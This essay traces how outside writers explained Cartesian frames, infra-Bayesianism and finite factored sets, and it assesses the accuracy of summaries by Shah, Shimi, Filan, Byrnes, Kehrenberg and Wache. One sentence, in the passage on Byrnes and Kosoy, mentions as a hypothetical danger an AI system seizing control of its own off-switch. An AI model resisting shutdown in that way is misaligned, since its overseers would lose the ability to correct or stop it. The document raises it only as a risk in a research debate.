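Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, devoted an entire issue of his weekly Alignment Newsletter to summarizing the sequence. He said he would leave out the category theory and explain the philosophical interpretations of the results instead. His summary has no matrices and doesn't mention Chu spaces, but it covers control, observation, levels of description, ways of dividing an agent into subagents, and time. Most of its sections on relations between frames end with the sequence's own terms, so readers can find the corresponding posts.

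Shah's opening example was deliberately unnatural. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. Shah correctly concluded that the atmosphere controls nothing. It can ensure "neutral or hot" by trapping sunlight, but it can't prevent "neutral or hot", because the world is still neutral if it doesn't trap sunlight and the ice sheets melt.

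He then split "neutral" into two worlds, one where sunlight was trapped and one where the ice melted. In that finer description, the atmosphere does control something, namely whether sunlight is trapped. Shah didn't point this out, although it would have shown newcomers that what an agent controls depends on how finely one describes the world.

Shah's account of observation also holds up well. He reported four of the sequence's equivalent definitions, including the one that uses the product. Another uses two operations. Internalizing a property gives the agent control of it, and externalizing the property gives that control to the environment. According to Shah, the agent can observe a property exactly when internalizing and then externalizing it gives back the original frame. The umbrella frames fit this definition. Internalizing the weather gives an agent that picks any of the four worlds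 directly. Externalizing it then gives the four-row matrix, whichever umbrella frame one started from, so only the agent that sees the weather gets its original frame back.

Shah also wrote that an observable property must be wholly under the environment's control, but warned that this was his own phrasing and Garrabrant might not agree with it. It is a fair paraphrase of the column condition, and Shah correctly added that this condition alone doesn't make a property observable.

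The weakest passage concerns morphisms, which Shah called interfaces. He wrote that if agent A can stand in for agent B, all of A's options must have equivalents in B, so A is in a sense weaker. He added that there were "a bunch of caveats", but didn't say what they were. One of them matters for an example in Garrabrant's slides, a frame with a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. A morphism runs from that frame to one in which the meteor always strikes and the agent has a single, useless option. By this measure, the agent in the second frame is at least as strong as the agent in the first, which may live to choose an umbrella. This makes sense if "strong" refers to guarantees, since the agent in the first frame can only guarantee things that are also true if the meteor strikes. A reader who took "weaker" to mean "has fewer options" would get this case wrong.

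Shah left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive, but he explained its two special cases, one in which an agent commits itself to some of its options and another in which several agents act as a team. In 2021, Garrabrant and two co-authors published a theorem showing that every subagent relation breaks down into one step of each kind, so Shah's readers missed less than the omission suggests.

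Shah first posted the text as a comment under Garrabrant's sequence, labeled "planned summary", which gave Garrabrant and other readers a chance to object before publication. One reply reads "Looks like a pretty good summary to me" and offers no corrections. The wording is what one would expect from Garrabrant, but nothing in it identifies the writer, so it may not be Garrabrant's endorsement. The published version differs from the planned one only in a few small grammar fixes, so nobody seems to have persuaded Shah to change the substance.

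Another retelling in the comments did receive a correction. A reader tried to rederive most of the theory's properties from the rows and columns of the matrix, and someone replied that the reader's version of control gave the wrong answer in one of Garrabrant's examples, apparently because it ruled out any set that shared a world with another row. In the four-row matrix, {ur, us} shares ur with the third row, but the agent still controls it because the "no umbrella" row contains neither world. The reader agreed and proposed a better rule, that some row must be disjoint from the set.

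### A list, a translation and a paper

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Garrabrant's, compiled a list of the sequence's definitions. The list helps readers who forget a term partway through the twelve posts, but it does little for those who don't yet see why the terms are useful.

*Cartesian frames as generalised models*, published in February 2021, re-expresses Garrabrant's structures in Stuart Armstrong's own formalism, generalised models. Readers need some grasp of both formalisms to benefit, so the post is a poor first introduction to either. But Garrabrant hadn't claimed that the two correspond, so Armstrong's post is closer to a contribution than to an explainer. It scored 20 points, compared with 157 for Garrabrant's introduction.

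In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) rewrote what they called a "fragment" of the theory for philosophers. They began with the matrix that decision theorists use to set an agent's acts against the possible states of the world. Decision theorists usually take the list of acts as given and ask which act is best. The three authors were interested in how one list of acts relates to another.

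Their main example is a driver who can go by the seaside or the highway. The numbers measure how much she likes each outcome.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At first she knows only the top two roads. When she discovers the third, she gains a row, and a morphism links the smaller frame to the larger one. The smaller frame can also describe a driver who has committed to avoiding the country road. In the theory's terms, she is an additive subagent of the driver with all three options. The theory probably connects most naturally to decision theory here, by treating one person before and after a commitment as two related agents.

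Garrabrant and colleagues also applied frames to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage, that an act that looks best in a simplified description of a decision may not be best in a more detailed one. In their example, an agent may or may not ask for chocolate, and likes apples and oranges equally. A detailed frame needs four columns, one for each combination of which fruit is available and whether there is chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, some columns become identical, and deleting the duplicates leaves two. The framework makes this simplification exact, but it doesn't prove that the best act remains best after every such simplification.

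Philosophers have argued over whether rational people can form an irrational group. Cartesian frames can also treat a group as an agent with its own options, so one can hold it to the same standard of rationality as its members. This remained a proposal, because saying that an agent maximises expected utility requires probabilities over environments, which were left for future work.

The paper and Shah's summary cover almost opposite selections of material. Shah's longest discussion is about observation, but the paper's main text defines neither observation nor control. The paper does give the general definition of a subagent in full, which Shah left out. Its authors may have judged that philosophers would find groups and commitments more interesting than the theory's substitutes for inputs and outputs.

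Garrabrant co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an outside account, however much of it Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild wrote. They could ask him about anything unclear, so their work isn't evidence that a person could learn the theory from the posts alone. His name on the paper also can't count as an endorsement of somebody else's explanation.

### Why so few people explained it

Shah's newsletter is the nearest thing to a full outside explainer of Cartesian frames. Infra-Bayesianism and factored sets each attracted standalone introductions over several years, but frames did not.

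Perhaps the original was clear enough. The LessWrong moderator who curated the introduction praised its clarity and said they had never seen mathematics come with so much helpful philosophical justification. Another reader called it a great introduction to Chu spaces. Shah mostly skipped the proofs and could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. Two readers went straight to using formal proof software, one to check an example and the other to formalise the theory's results. Nobody has reported "bouncing off" frames in the way Demski described for infra-Bayesianism.

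The evidence is more mixed than this suggests. Ben Pace, who gave the introduction a very high rating in LessWrong's annual review, recalled that he "didn't get the idea at all" the first few times he read the mathematics, and understood it only after seeing some examples and thinking about them. The praise was also mostly for the opening post. The eleven later posts scored between 20 and 62 points, so readers lost interest much as they did with the other two theories. The introduction's clarity can explain why nobody rewrote it, but the material on subagents and multiplicative operations could well have used an explainer.

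Shah's summary probably didn't satisfy the demand for introductions by itself, because he also summarised infra-Bayesianism, and people kept writing introductions to that for years. Garrabrant's own teaching is no more likely to have satisfied it. He gave talks and held office hours on four Sundays, and Appel ran a group readthrough, but infra-Bayesianism had a readthrough too.

The timing of Garrabrant's next theory fits the record better. He introduced finite factored sets on 23 May 2021, a little over six months after the last post on frames. In Filan's interview with him that June, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), the relation to Cartesian frames was one of ten topics. Explainers can take much longer than six months to appear. Wache's account of factored sets came out nineteen months after the original. Anyone who took that long to explain frames would have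 finished after Garrabrant had moved to another theory. Kosoy and Appel, by contrast, were still developing infra-Bayesianism in 2022, and its supporters were willing to pay people to explain it.

Garrabrant hadn't abandoned frames completely, since the paper for philosophers came out four months after factored sets. Other people hadn't forgotten them either. *Chu are you?*, a post from November 2021, explains Chu spaces from scratch through the allowed ways of colouring a set of pieces. It makes the backward function in a morphism easier to understand by describing it as a check on the forward function. The forward function gives a proposed place for each piece, and the backward function checks that the proposal breaks none of the original rules. The post promises another on how Chu spaces relate to Cartesian frames, among other subjects. That sequel would have been close to the missing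 explainer, but it isn't among the later posts that link to Garrabrant's introduction.

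## The first explainers of infra-Bayesianism, 2021

Four accounts of infra-Bayesianism for newcomers appeared in 2021: a written guide in January, a podcast interview in March, a newsletter summary, and a long post in September about Kosoy's research as a whole. Each had to explain the prior over hypotheses, the off-branch value and the Nirvana trick, or openly omit them.

### A guide to the original posts

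Adam Shimi wrote *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* for people who were willing to try the original posts but likely to get lost in them. He suggested either skimming it for the general idea or spending between two hours and a whole afternoon on it.

Shimi's most useful simplification was to consider only histories up to a fixed length. There are then finitely many outcomes, so a measure is a list of numbers, one per outcome, and the constant b adds one more number. His readers therefore needed only linear algebra, rather than the functional analysis that Kosoy and Appel needed because they allowed infinite histories.

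One can draw an infradistribution when there is a single outcome, and Shimi included a picture of this that he had learned from Appel. Only the utility f of that outcome varies, so each pair (m, b) is a straight line with slope m, starting at height b. The expected value is the lower edge of all the lines. For example, the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 1) give min(2f, 1), which rises to 1 at f = 0.5 and then stays level. Expected values in this theory are concave because the lower edge of a group of straight lines can only bend downwards. One can also recover the set from the curve by collecting every line that never dips below it.

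Shimi explained the prior less well. He told readers that "we only know the possible “worlds”, not their respective probability", and had Murphy choose the worst of them. He left out that the agent has ordinary probabilities over many such sets. This omission doesn't make his formal definitions wrong, because one can combine weighted sets into a single infradistribution. But a reader who relied on the informal account would expect the gambler who fears a meteor to be indifferent between the two slot machines.

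Shimi included off-branch value, which he called "off-history" utility. The agent has to remember what it would be getting "if you were not in the history you're seeing". His main illustration was Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver can tell that the traveller will pay on reaching the city. A traveller who always does what is best at the moment won't pay once safe, so doesn't get the lift. This is a good argument for commitment, but it depends on a driver who can predict what the traveller will do. The coin game in the 2020 introduction has no predictor, and naive updating still goes wrong there. Shimi mentioned that game without working through it, so his readers could easily conclude that off-branch value matters only when somebody is predicting the agent.

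Shimi explained the Nirvana trick correctly, including that it works because Murphy will "never choose an environment where Nirvana can be reached". He also said that a well-behaved belief function gives an infradistribution for each policy, which Kosoy and Appel had not stated outright in the original.

Shimi's treatment of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes contains a mistake. He compared an agent that takes one box if the million-dollar box is full and both if it is empty with an agent that always takes both. The predictor fills the box for the first agent and leaves it empty for the second, but Shimi reversed this. He wrote that the box can be empty for the first agent but not for the second, because the predictor foresees that the second would take both "and thus will make the box full every time".

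He is still right to conclude that the problem violates pseudocausality. Both agents take both boxes when they see the million-dollar box empty, so they act identically in that situation, yet it can arise for only one of them.

Shimi thanked Kosoy and Appel for their feedback and for answering all his questions, but the post still contained the mistake. It shows no comments, so no one publicly checked its accuracy.

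The guide also keeps much of the original's difficulty because it follows the same order. Readers meet sa-measures, seven conditions on infradistributions and a duality theorem before they reach the Nirvana trick. Shimi referred to many of the concepts by their definition numbers from the original posts and admitted that he didn't know exactly where one of the seven conditions mattered.

### Questions put to an originator

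Filan's interview with Kosoy is only loosely an outside explainer, because Filan chose the questions but Kosoy, an originator of the theory, did nearly all the explaining. The interview was for listeners who might never read the posts, and Kosoy began with the problem and a few examples instead of definitions. She mentioned sa-measures briefly and called them "just a technicality".

On the first point, she told Filan that the theory works like Bayesianism "in the sense that you have a prior over hypotheses". On the second, she explained that the constant "is keeping track of the expected utility in counterfactual scenarios". On the third, she described the infinite reward for defying a prediction and concluded that "the predictions becoming false can never be the worst case".

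The format also let Kosoy correct her questioner immediately. When she was describing a link between infra-Bayesianism and logic, Filan suggested that the two basic operations on sets of distributions were intersection and union. Kosoy replied, "It's intersect and convex hull because they have to be convex." Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of an event between 0.1 and 0.2 and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.7. Their union isn't convex because it has a gap between 0.2 and 0.6. The convex hull fills the gap and runs from 0.1 to 0.7.

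Kosoy then noted that this changes the logic. One example uses three hypotheses, that the probability is exactly 0, exactly 0.5 or exactly 1. "0 or 1" now means the whole interval from 0 to 1, so "0.5 and (0 or 1)" leaves 0.5, while "(0.5 and 0) or (0.5 and 1)" leaves nothing. In ordinary logic, the two expressions would be equivalent.

A longer exchange dealt with the transparent boxes, where a wrong prediction can go undetected. Kosoy suggested making the agent a little noisy, so that it sometimes does the opposite of what it intends. Filan asked twice how this would help, since the predictor could still leave the box empty. Kosoy explained that in the agent's model the noise also affects the box. The predictor guesses the intended action, a biased coin occasionally reverses that guess, and the result determines whether the box is full. A wrong guess therefore sometimes produces a full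 box. The agent's response then exposes the error, and the infinite reward removes that guess from the worst cases. Kosoy thought the method worked but found it "a little hacky".

Mistakes can also go uncorrected in a live conversation. Kosoy introduced her example of an infinite bit sequence with the even bits all zero, but then described the set of distributions in which the odd bits are zero, and Filan didn't stop her. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum later said they got lost at the sentence about the set of distributions, though that unfamiliar idea may have been enough to confuse them.

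The interview also didn't explain how an agent learns that one of its sets contains the real world, because Filan didn't ask about it. When a listener raised this afterwards, Filan answered that he hadn't understood the learning theory himself and "was too afraid to ask".

### What the interview left listeners asking

The episode has only 35 points and 12 comments on LessWrong, but it led to a more detailed public discussion than Shimi's guide did. In late March, a group met online to listen to it for half an hour and discuss it for another hour and a half. They posted what confused them, and at least one of the theory's originators replied.

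One participant asked how an agent stops paying attention to a hypothesis on which everything goes badly. The answer was that a hypothesis's weight after an observation depends on the gap between its best and worst remaining values. In the 2020 coin game, these were 0.75 and 0.25 after the coin showed heads, a gap of 0.5. If the agent is doomed whatever it does, the gap is zero and the hypothesis no longer affects the decision. Shimi had not explained this, and neither had Kosoy in the interview, although it is part of why an infra-Bayesian agent isn't paralysed by fear.

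Another participant raised Dutch books, combinations of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. They are a standard argument for having Bayesian beliefs. The originator replied that the answer might depend on the particular argument, but that infra-Bayesian agents can avoid Dutch books by being equivalent to certain Bayesians. If the agent has random bits that its environment can't predict, its best policy is an equilibrium strategy in a game against Murphy. That strategy is also a best response to Murphy's own strategy, so a Bayesian who expected Murphy to play that way could choose it too.

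The most interesting dispute was about the bit sequence. Kosoy had used it to show why a Bayesian fails, but a listener thought that a Bayesian who considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones would still learn that the even bits are zero, whatever the odd bits were. The listener eventually accepted the counterargument that any hypothesis that fits the data so far must list all the odd bits seen. Once it does, "the even bits are always 0" is hardly simpler than "the even bits are 0 until the list runs out, and then 1", because the list already marks where the change comes. Another well-informed reply still granted that such a Bayesian could probably handle this particular pattern, though not more general relations between bits. The example therefore explains the purpose of a set of distributions better than it proves that a Bayesian must fail.

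Asked for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, someone in the discussion answered that an evil deity called Murphy had picked the worst possible world for you before you were born. This simplification is misleading because it describes an agent with one enormous set and no prior. Readers of Shimi's informal account could easily make the same mistake.

### Shah's two levels

Rohin Shah had summarised Cartesian frames from Garrabrant's posts. For infra-Bayesianism, he wrote that he had "finally understood this sequence enough to write a summary" and credited Filan's episode. He was writing for his newsletter's subscribers, who wanted the main idea and mostly would not read the proofs.

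Shah divided an agent's uncertainty into two levels. The agent can assign probabilities to the things in the bottom level but not to those in the top level. In the bit example, the top level could list every pattern of odd bits, and the bottom level several possible rules for the even ones. An ordinary Bayesian assigns probabilities at both levels and multiplies them to get a single distribution. Shah introduced the new idea by asking, "what if we just… not put a probability distribution over the top level?" That leaves the agent with a set of distributions.

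This picture handles the first point better than Shimi's account because it represents ordinary probabilities as well as complete ignorance. A reader can still misapply it. Suppose an agent gives two hypotheses a probability of 0.5 each, and both leave open whether a switch is on or off. A bet pays 1 if the first hypothesis is true and the switch is on, or if the second is true and the switch is off. If both hypotheses share one switch setting, the bet is worth 0.5 whether the switch is on or off. But Kosoy and Appel's formula takes the worst case separately within each hypothesis, so the bet is worth 0. To match the formula, each possibility at the top level has to specify a setting for each hypothesis.

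The two levels describe an agent's beliefs at one moment, so they cover neither the off-branch value nor the Nirvana trick.

As he had done with Garrabrant, Shah posted his planned summary as a comment under the original introduction, where Kosoy and Appel could object to it. Neither is known to have endorsed or corrected it.

### A short account with the originator's replies

Steven Byrnes wrote *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) for people with minimal knowledge of mathematics or theoretical computer science. He labelled his confidence "Low" and gave infra-Bayesianism one short subsection.

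Byrnes's preparation for it is probably the gentlest of the four. He asked readers to think of the conservation of energy as a hypothesis. It doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and scientists don't count that against it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis likewise makes no predictions about some questions, and an agent that knows nothing has the set of all distributions as its hypothesis. Byrnes also quoted Kosoy's bit example, lightly edited so that the odd bits are all zero.

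Byrnes correctly describes the prior as an agent's collection of hypotheses with a credence for each. He leaves out updating and decisions, which he calls "way outside the scope of this post". The omission is fair, but his readers learn what a hypothesis is without learning that the agent plans for the worst case.

In a later, less careful passage, Byrnes described the "(infra)Bayesian" approach as a mechanical process that, in the simplest case, just adjusts a list of credences after each observation. That describes an ordinary Bayesian update, but an infra-Bayesian update also changes the sets themselves.

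Kosoy read a draft, and Byrnes printed nine of her replies beside the passages they concerned. Two were about infra-Bayesianism. He had compared it to a prediction market, in which each trader bets only on familiar subjects, and wondered whether infra-Bayesianism might be too hard to compute. Kosoy answered that the market approach covers only agents that predict, whereas infra-Bayesianism also covers agents that act. She saw "no reason at all" to think infra-Bayesianism was harder to compute. She didn't dispute his explanation of hypotheses, which is better evidence of its accuracy than the silence under Shimi's guide, though not an endorsement, because she had read the post and objected to other parts of it.

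They disagreed mostly about her wider programme. Kosoy wants to prove regret bounds, which limit how far an algorithm's score can fall short of the best possible score. Byrnes doubted that anyone could prove such bounds for very capable AI without directly addressing particular dangers, such as a system that seizes control of its own off-switch. Kosoy compared her approach to cryptography, where a proof can rule out every attack, under certain assumptions, without listing them.

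### What readers found helpful

Shah said most clearly which piece made the theory intelligible, and he named the interview. A participant in the listening session called the bit example "really helpful for intuition building" and also liked the Nirvana example, but still didn't understand the point of convex sets, or why a rule for revising beliefs should include utility from another branch. A listener with a humanities degree followed the first twenty minutes or so, then paused at 28:19 to look up convex sets, and said no earlier episode had required this. Byrnes recommended both Shimi's guide and the interview to readers who wanted more explanation.

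This evidence comes only from people who chose to comment. Readers who gave up after a page rarely say so, and Demski's complaint a year later suggests there were many of them. Still, the comments suggest that the interview worked best for people like Shah, who had already struggled with the posts and needed someone to explain how the parts fit together.

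## Finite factored sets and their explainers, 2021 to 2024

A correlation between two facts usually doesn't show which came first. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed methods that can sometimes determine this without an experiment. An analyst starts with a list of variables and the joint probabilities of their values. The analyst works out which variables are independent of each other, then looks for diagrams of arrows from causes to effects that would produce the same pattern of independence.

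Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objected that somebody has to choose the variables before Pearl's method can be used. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, may be reasoning about the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible worlds and a probability for each, and to treat every question about those worlds as a variable. Pearl's basic method doesn't work in that setting, because the answers to some questions completely determine the answers to others. Finite factored sets are Garrabrant's replacement for Pearl's diagrams.

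### Four worlds and three questions

Take four worlds, each consisting of two bits: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap, so one can think of the partition as a question and the parts as its possible answers. Three partitions divide the four worlds into pairs:

- X asks for the first bit, and its parts are {00, 01} and {10, 11}.
- Y asks for the second bit, and its parts are {00, 10} and {01, 11}.
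- Z asks whether the bits differ, and its parts are {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

A factorisation is a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one answer to each always picks out exactly one world. A partition with only one part can't be a factor. X and Y form a factorisation. So do X and Z, because the first bit and whether the second differs from it together determine both bits. Y and Z form one for the same reason. X, Y and Z together don't, because no world matches the answers 0, 0 and "different". The only other factorisation has a single factor, D, the question of which of the four worlds is the real one.

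A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations. A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorisation, but a set of six has 61 and a set of twelve has 13,638,241. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't list the sequence, and he added it in April 2021.

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the partition's value. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One partition is strictly before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

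| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | Time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | X and Y before Z |
| X and Z | {X} | {X, Z} | {Z} | X and Z before Y |
| Y and Z | {Y, Z} | {Y} | {Z} | Y and Z before X |
| D | {D} | {D} | {D} | none before another |

In his introductory talk, published on LessWrong as an edited transcript, Garrabrant compared a history to the past light cone of an event in physics, the region that could have influenced it. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, with the cells of the starting board as the factors. Nine starting cells determine whether a given cell is alive after one step, and 25 determine whether it is alive after two. The 25 include the nine, so the cell's state after one step comes before its state after two.

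### Which bit came first

In practice one has to infer the factorisation from probabilities. If X and Y are correlated, Pearl's method can't order them, because X may influence Y, Y may influence X, or something else may influence both. Garrabrant also asked whether X is independent of Z. If it is, and both answers to Z are possible, he could conclude that X comes before Y.

A later explainer by Magdalena Wache supplied numbers for this, giving the worlds 00, 01, 10 and 11 probabilities of 1, 9, 81 and 9 percent. The first bit is 0 with probability 10 percent, and the bits match with probability 10 percent. Both happen together with probability 1 percent, which is 10 percent of 10 percent, so X and Z are independent. X and Y are not, because when the second bit is 0, the probability that the first bit is 0 falls from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

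In the short proof, H(X), H(Y) and H(Z) denote the three histories, and X and Z are assumed to be orthogonal because they are independent.

1. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). H(X) shares nothing with H(Z), so all of it lies in H(Y).
2. Suppose H(X) and H(Y) were equal. Anyone who knows X and Y can work out Z, so H(Z) would lie inside H(X). The two share nothing, so H(Z) would be empty, and Z could have only one answer. But both answers are possible, so H(X) must be smaller than H(Y).

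The conclusion holds in every model that fits these facts. A model is a factored set plus a function that assigns each of its elements to one of the four worlds, so it can contain details that the four worlds leave out.

Garrabrant hoped to use the same reasoning to tell natural concepts from contrived ones. Suppose an object is either blue or green and, independently, carries a 0 or a 1. If the colours are also coded as bits, the object can be called "grue" or "bleen" depending on whether its two bits differ (their XOR). If the probabilities look like those above, colour comes before grueness, which is a reason to treat colour as the more basic property.

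### Conditioning, and a theorem about every distribution

Pearl's method relies heavily on conditional independence, which is independence once one knows some further fact. Garrabrant's counterpart is the conditional history. If E is a set of worlds, the history of X given E is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

- within E, the answers to the factors in H are enough to work out X;
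- if one takes the answers to H from one world in E and the answers to all other factors from another world in E, the combined world is also in E.

Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, calls the requirement about combining worlds the rectangle condition. It is needed, for example, when the factors are X and Y and we learn that the bits match, so E is {00, 11}. Taking X from 00 and Y from 11 gives 01, which isn't in E, so no history given E can contain one factor without the other. X and Y therefore both have the history {X, Y} given E and are no longer orthogonal. This is correct because when the bits match, each reveals the other.

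X and Y are conditionally orthogonal given Z if their conditional histories share no factor, whatever the answer to Z. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem links this to probability. X and Y are conditionally orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every probability distribution on the factored set,

P(x and z) × P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) × P(z)

for all answers x, y and z. A distribution on the factored set has to make the factors independent of each other. The equation is the ordinary definition of conditional independence. By Garrabrant's recollection, the proof took about eight pages. It represents sets of worlds as polynomials and uses the fact that polynomials factorise in only one way.

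The word "every" is essential. If the factors X and Y are independent fair coins, Z is independent of X even though X is in Z's history. The theorem still holds, because X and Z stop being independent if the second coin is slightly biased. But someone who saw only the fair coins and read every independence as orthogonality would conclude that no two of the three histories overlap. Since any two of X, Y and Z determine the third, all three histories would then have to be empty, and no factored set would fit two fair coins.

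Inferring time therefore requires an assumption that the independences in the data aren't numerical coincidences. Pearl's approach needs a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

### Remarks from the audience

In June 2021, Rob Bensinger published the transcript of another talk by Garrabrant, with excerpts from the audience's text chat and shared document. Garrabrant is listed as a co-author, so the transcript isn't an outside explainer, but outsiders wrote much of the commentary, and some of it is easier to follow than the definitions.

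John Wentworth suggested thinking of a factored set as a set with a coordinate system attached, in which each factor groups the points that share one coordinate. He thought this was easier to start with than partitions. Ramana Kumar, who was formalising the results in proof software, suggested treating partitions as functions that measure something about a world. Others used the chat to clear up confusion, such as whether the multiplication sign in the slides meant intersection. Filan had liked having pictures of causality, and he asked whether factored sets had any.

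The commentary gave newcomers little help with conditional histories. In the talk whose shorter transcript is on LessWrong, Garrabrant had declined to give an intuition for the rectangle condition and asked listeners to judge it by its consequences. Filan's AXRP interview with him that June opened with a warning that it assumed more knowledge than other episodes.

### Worked examples by Filan and Kehrenberg

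Filan published two examples of his own on consecutive days in July. He had understood the definition only an hour before writing the first, and knew of nobody else who had shown in public that they understood it. In the first example, points have four coordinates, and E contains the points whose first three coordinates add up to 1. Given E, the first coordinate's history contains the first three factors, while the fourth coordinate's history contains only the fourth factor. Filan showed why with the point (0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7). Each coordinate is compatible with E on its own, but the first three add up to 1.3, so seeing that the point lies outside E requires checking those three together.

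Filan was dissatisfied that conditioning had only destroyed orthogonality, so he wrote a second example in which conditioning creates it. Bob and Charlie both measure Alice's height with instruments that have independent errors. The factors are her height and the two errors. Each measurement's history consists of the height and one error, so the two histories overlap. Given that Alice is two metres tall, each measurement depends only on its own error, and the measurements become orthogonal. Filan added that Alice's height and the two measurements couldn't have been the factors because they aren't independent, though a beginner could easily choose them.

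This second example is the best short introduction to conditional orthogonality, and it is correct. Garrabrant isn't known to have commented on it. A commenter on the first example, clearly Garrabrant because he referred to "my results", thanked Filan for writing it. Filan had used real numbers, although the theory covers only finite sets, and had suggested rounding them to two decimal places. Garrabrant conjectured that the rounding was unnecessary because his results should hold whenever the number of factors is finite. He corrected nothing in the explanation, but he didn't say it was right.

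Thomas Kehrenberg observed in March 2022 that factored sets had little secondary literature. In *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, he translated three standard diagrams from Pearl's theory into factored sets: two causes with one effect, a chain of three variables, and one cause with two effects. He made each source of randomness a factor and defined the remaining variables as functions of the factors. Causes then came before their effects, though he noted that he had built the sets to produce this order.

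Kehrenberg's example with two causes contains an error. The causes are bits, and there is also a six-sided die. The effect is 1 if exactly one cause is 1, except that a roll of 6 always makes it 0. He correctly showed that the history of the first cause, given an effect of 1, can't be that cause alone. Combining the first cause from a world where only it is 1 with everything else from a world where only the second cause is 1 makes both causes 1 and the effect 0. He then added both the second cause and the die to the history, but he should have added only the second cause. The effect is 1 when the causes differ and the roll is between 1 and 5, so every allowed pair of causes can occur with every allowed roll.

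Kehrenberg probably made the mistake because he took the rectangle condition to require that either the history or the remaining factors be enough, on their own, to tell whether a world is in E. The definition requires only that one can check the two groups separately. His main conclusion still holds, because the histories of the two causes overlap. He had warned readers that he might have "missed the entire point" of the theory. Garrabrant isn't known to have endorsed or corrected the post.

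Kehrenberg ended by wondering whether there was a way to draw factored sets that felt as natural as Pearl's diagrams.

### Wache's pictures

Wache (2022) illustrated the theory with drawings in *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, posted that December. She wrote it for a distillation workshop that Wentworth led at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

Wache represented worlds as coloured shapes and partitions as their properties. A set with one blue square, one orange square, one blue circle and one orange circle has the factors colour and shape, because each combination occurs exactly once. Readers then decide whether colour and shape are still factors of a set with no orange star or orange circle (they aren't). In other exercises, readers find the history of a property, decide whether two properties are orthogonal, or work out which of two comes first. Each exercise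 uses one new definition, and the answer follows immediately. In one, readers find the history of a partition with a single part. This history is empty because answering a question with only one possible answer requires no information.

kave, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, curated the post and described the mental picture it had left. In this picture, a factorisation is a box with one dimension for each factor, and the history of a property consists of the dimensions along which the property doesn't extend fully. The box is Wentworth's coordinate system in a form that makes histories visible.

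Suppose eight objects sit at the corners of a cube, one for each combination of two colours, two shapes and filled or empty. The property "is an orange circle" covers two corners, joined by an edge along the filled-or-empty dimension. It includes both values of that dimension but only one colour and one shape, so its history is {colour, shape}. A blue object's colour is enough to show that it isn't an orange circle, but shape still belongs in the history because the factors must determine the answer for every object.

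The box is exactly right for unconditional histories, where a factor is in a property's history if moving along that dimension can ever change the property's value. It stops working under conditioning. If one learns that two bits match, the remaining worlds are opposite corners of a square. No move along a single side leads from one to the other, so a property X that differs between them would appear to have an empty history, although its history contains both factors. A reader has to add the rectangle condition, which in this picture means that the remaining worlds must form a box whose sides are the history and the rest of the factors.

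Wache avoided this problem by leaving out the definition of conditional orthogonality and linking to it. She was open about the omission, and it was reasonable, but she still presented the theorem about conditional orthogonality as the central result. Her readers learn that the theorem matters but not how to apply it, which Filan's two examples show.

### Where the pictures stopped helping

Besides the drawings, kave liked the exercises, the clear links to Pearl, the emphasis on the main results and Wache's replies to comments. Kave's reservations were that the pictures became less helpful towards the end and that Wache emphasised causal inference where the original had temporal inference.

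Wache's pictures are less useful when she turns to inference. She takes the distribution of 1, 9, 81 and 9 percent and tries three factorisations. X and Y fail as factors because they would be orthogonal, but they are dependent in the data. The single factor D fails because X and Z would share it, but they are independent in the data. X and Z work, and in that model X comes before Y. These steps are correct, but the conclusion has to hold in every model, and a drawing can show only one at a time. Wache says this can be proved but doesn't give the proof. Garrabrant's two-step argument needs no picture and would have fitted in a paragraph.

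She also oversimplified the fundamental theorem. In her version, two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent. She acknowledges in a footnote that the truth is more complicated and brings in the function from the model to the worlds, but she doesn't restore the words "in every probability distribution". The two fair coins are a counterexample to her version.

Readers soon found the gap, and one wrote a short program that chose the second bit, Y, before the first, X. Y was 1 with probability 18 percent. If Y was 1, X was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and if Y was 0, X was 1 with probability 81/82. The program produced Wache's distribution, with Y causing X. Wache agreed that Y was the cause in this program but replied that such cases have measure zero, meaning they are a vanishingly small share of all the ways Y could influence X. For example, if X is instead 1 with probability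 60 percent when Y is 1, then X is 0 with probability 8.2 percent and the bits match with probability 11.8 percent. Independence would require both to happen about 0.97 percent of the time, but they happen 1 percent of the time. If X and Z are separate sources, however, they stay independent whatever their probabilities.

The reader accepted this, but another commenter didn't. Theorems that make such coincidences negligible rely on assumptions, and this commenter couldn't see why those assumptions should hold for a variable like Z, which is constructed from X and Y. Wache conceded that the conditions of the theorem under discussion weren't met. Someone else noted that exact independence itself has measure zero, so one can't dismiss a possibility just because it has measure zero. The commenter who had objected later said that nobody had stated a precise and reasonable assumption that would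 rule out Y causing X. The objection seems right. Wache's example shows that if the independence isn't a coincidence, X comes before Y, which is weaker than her statement that "we also know that X causes Y".

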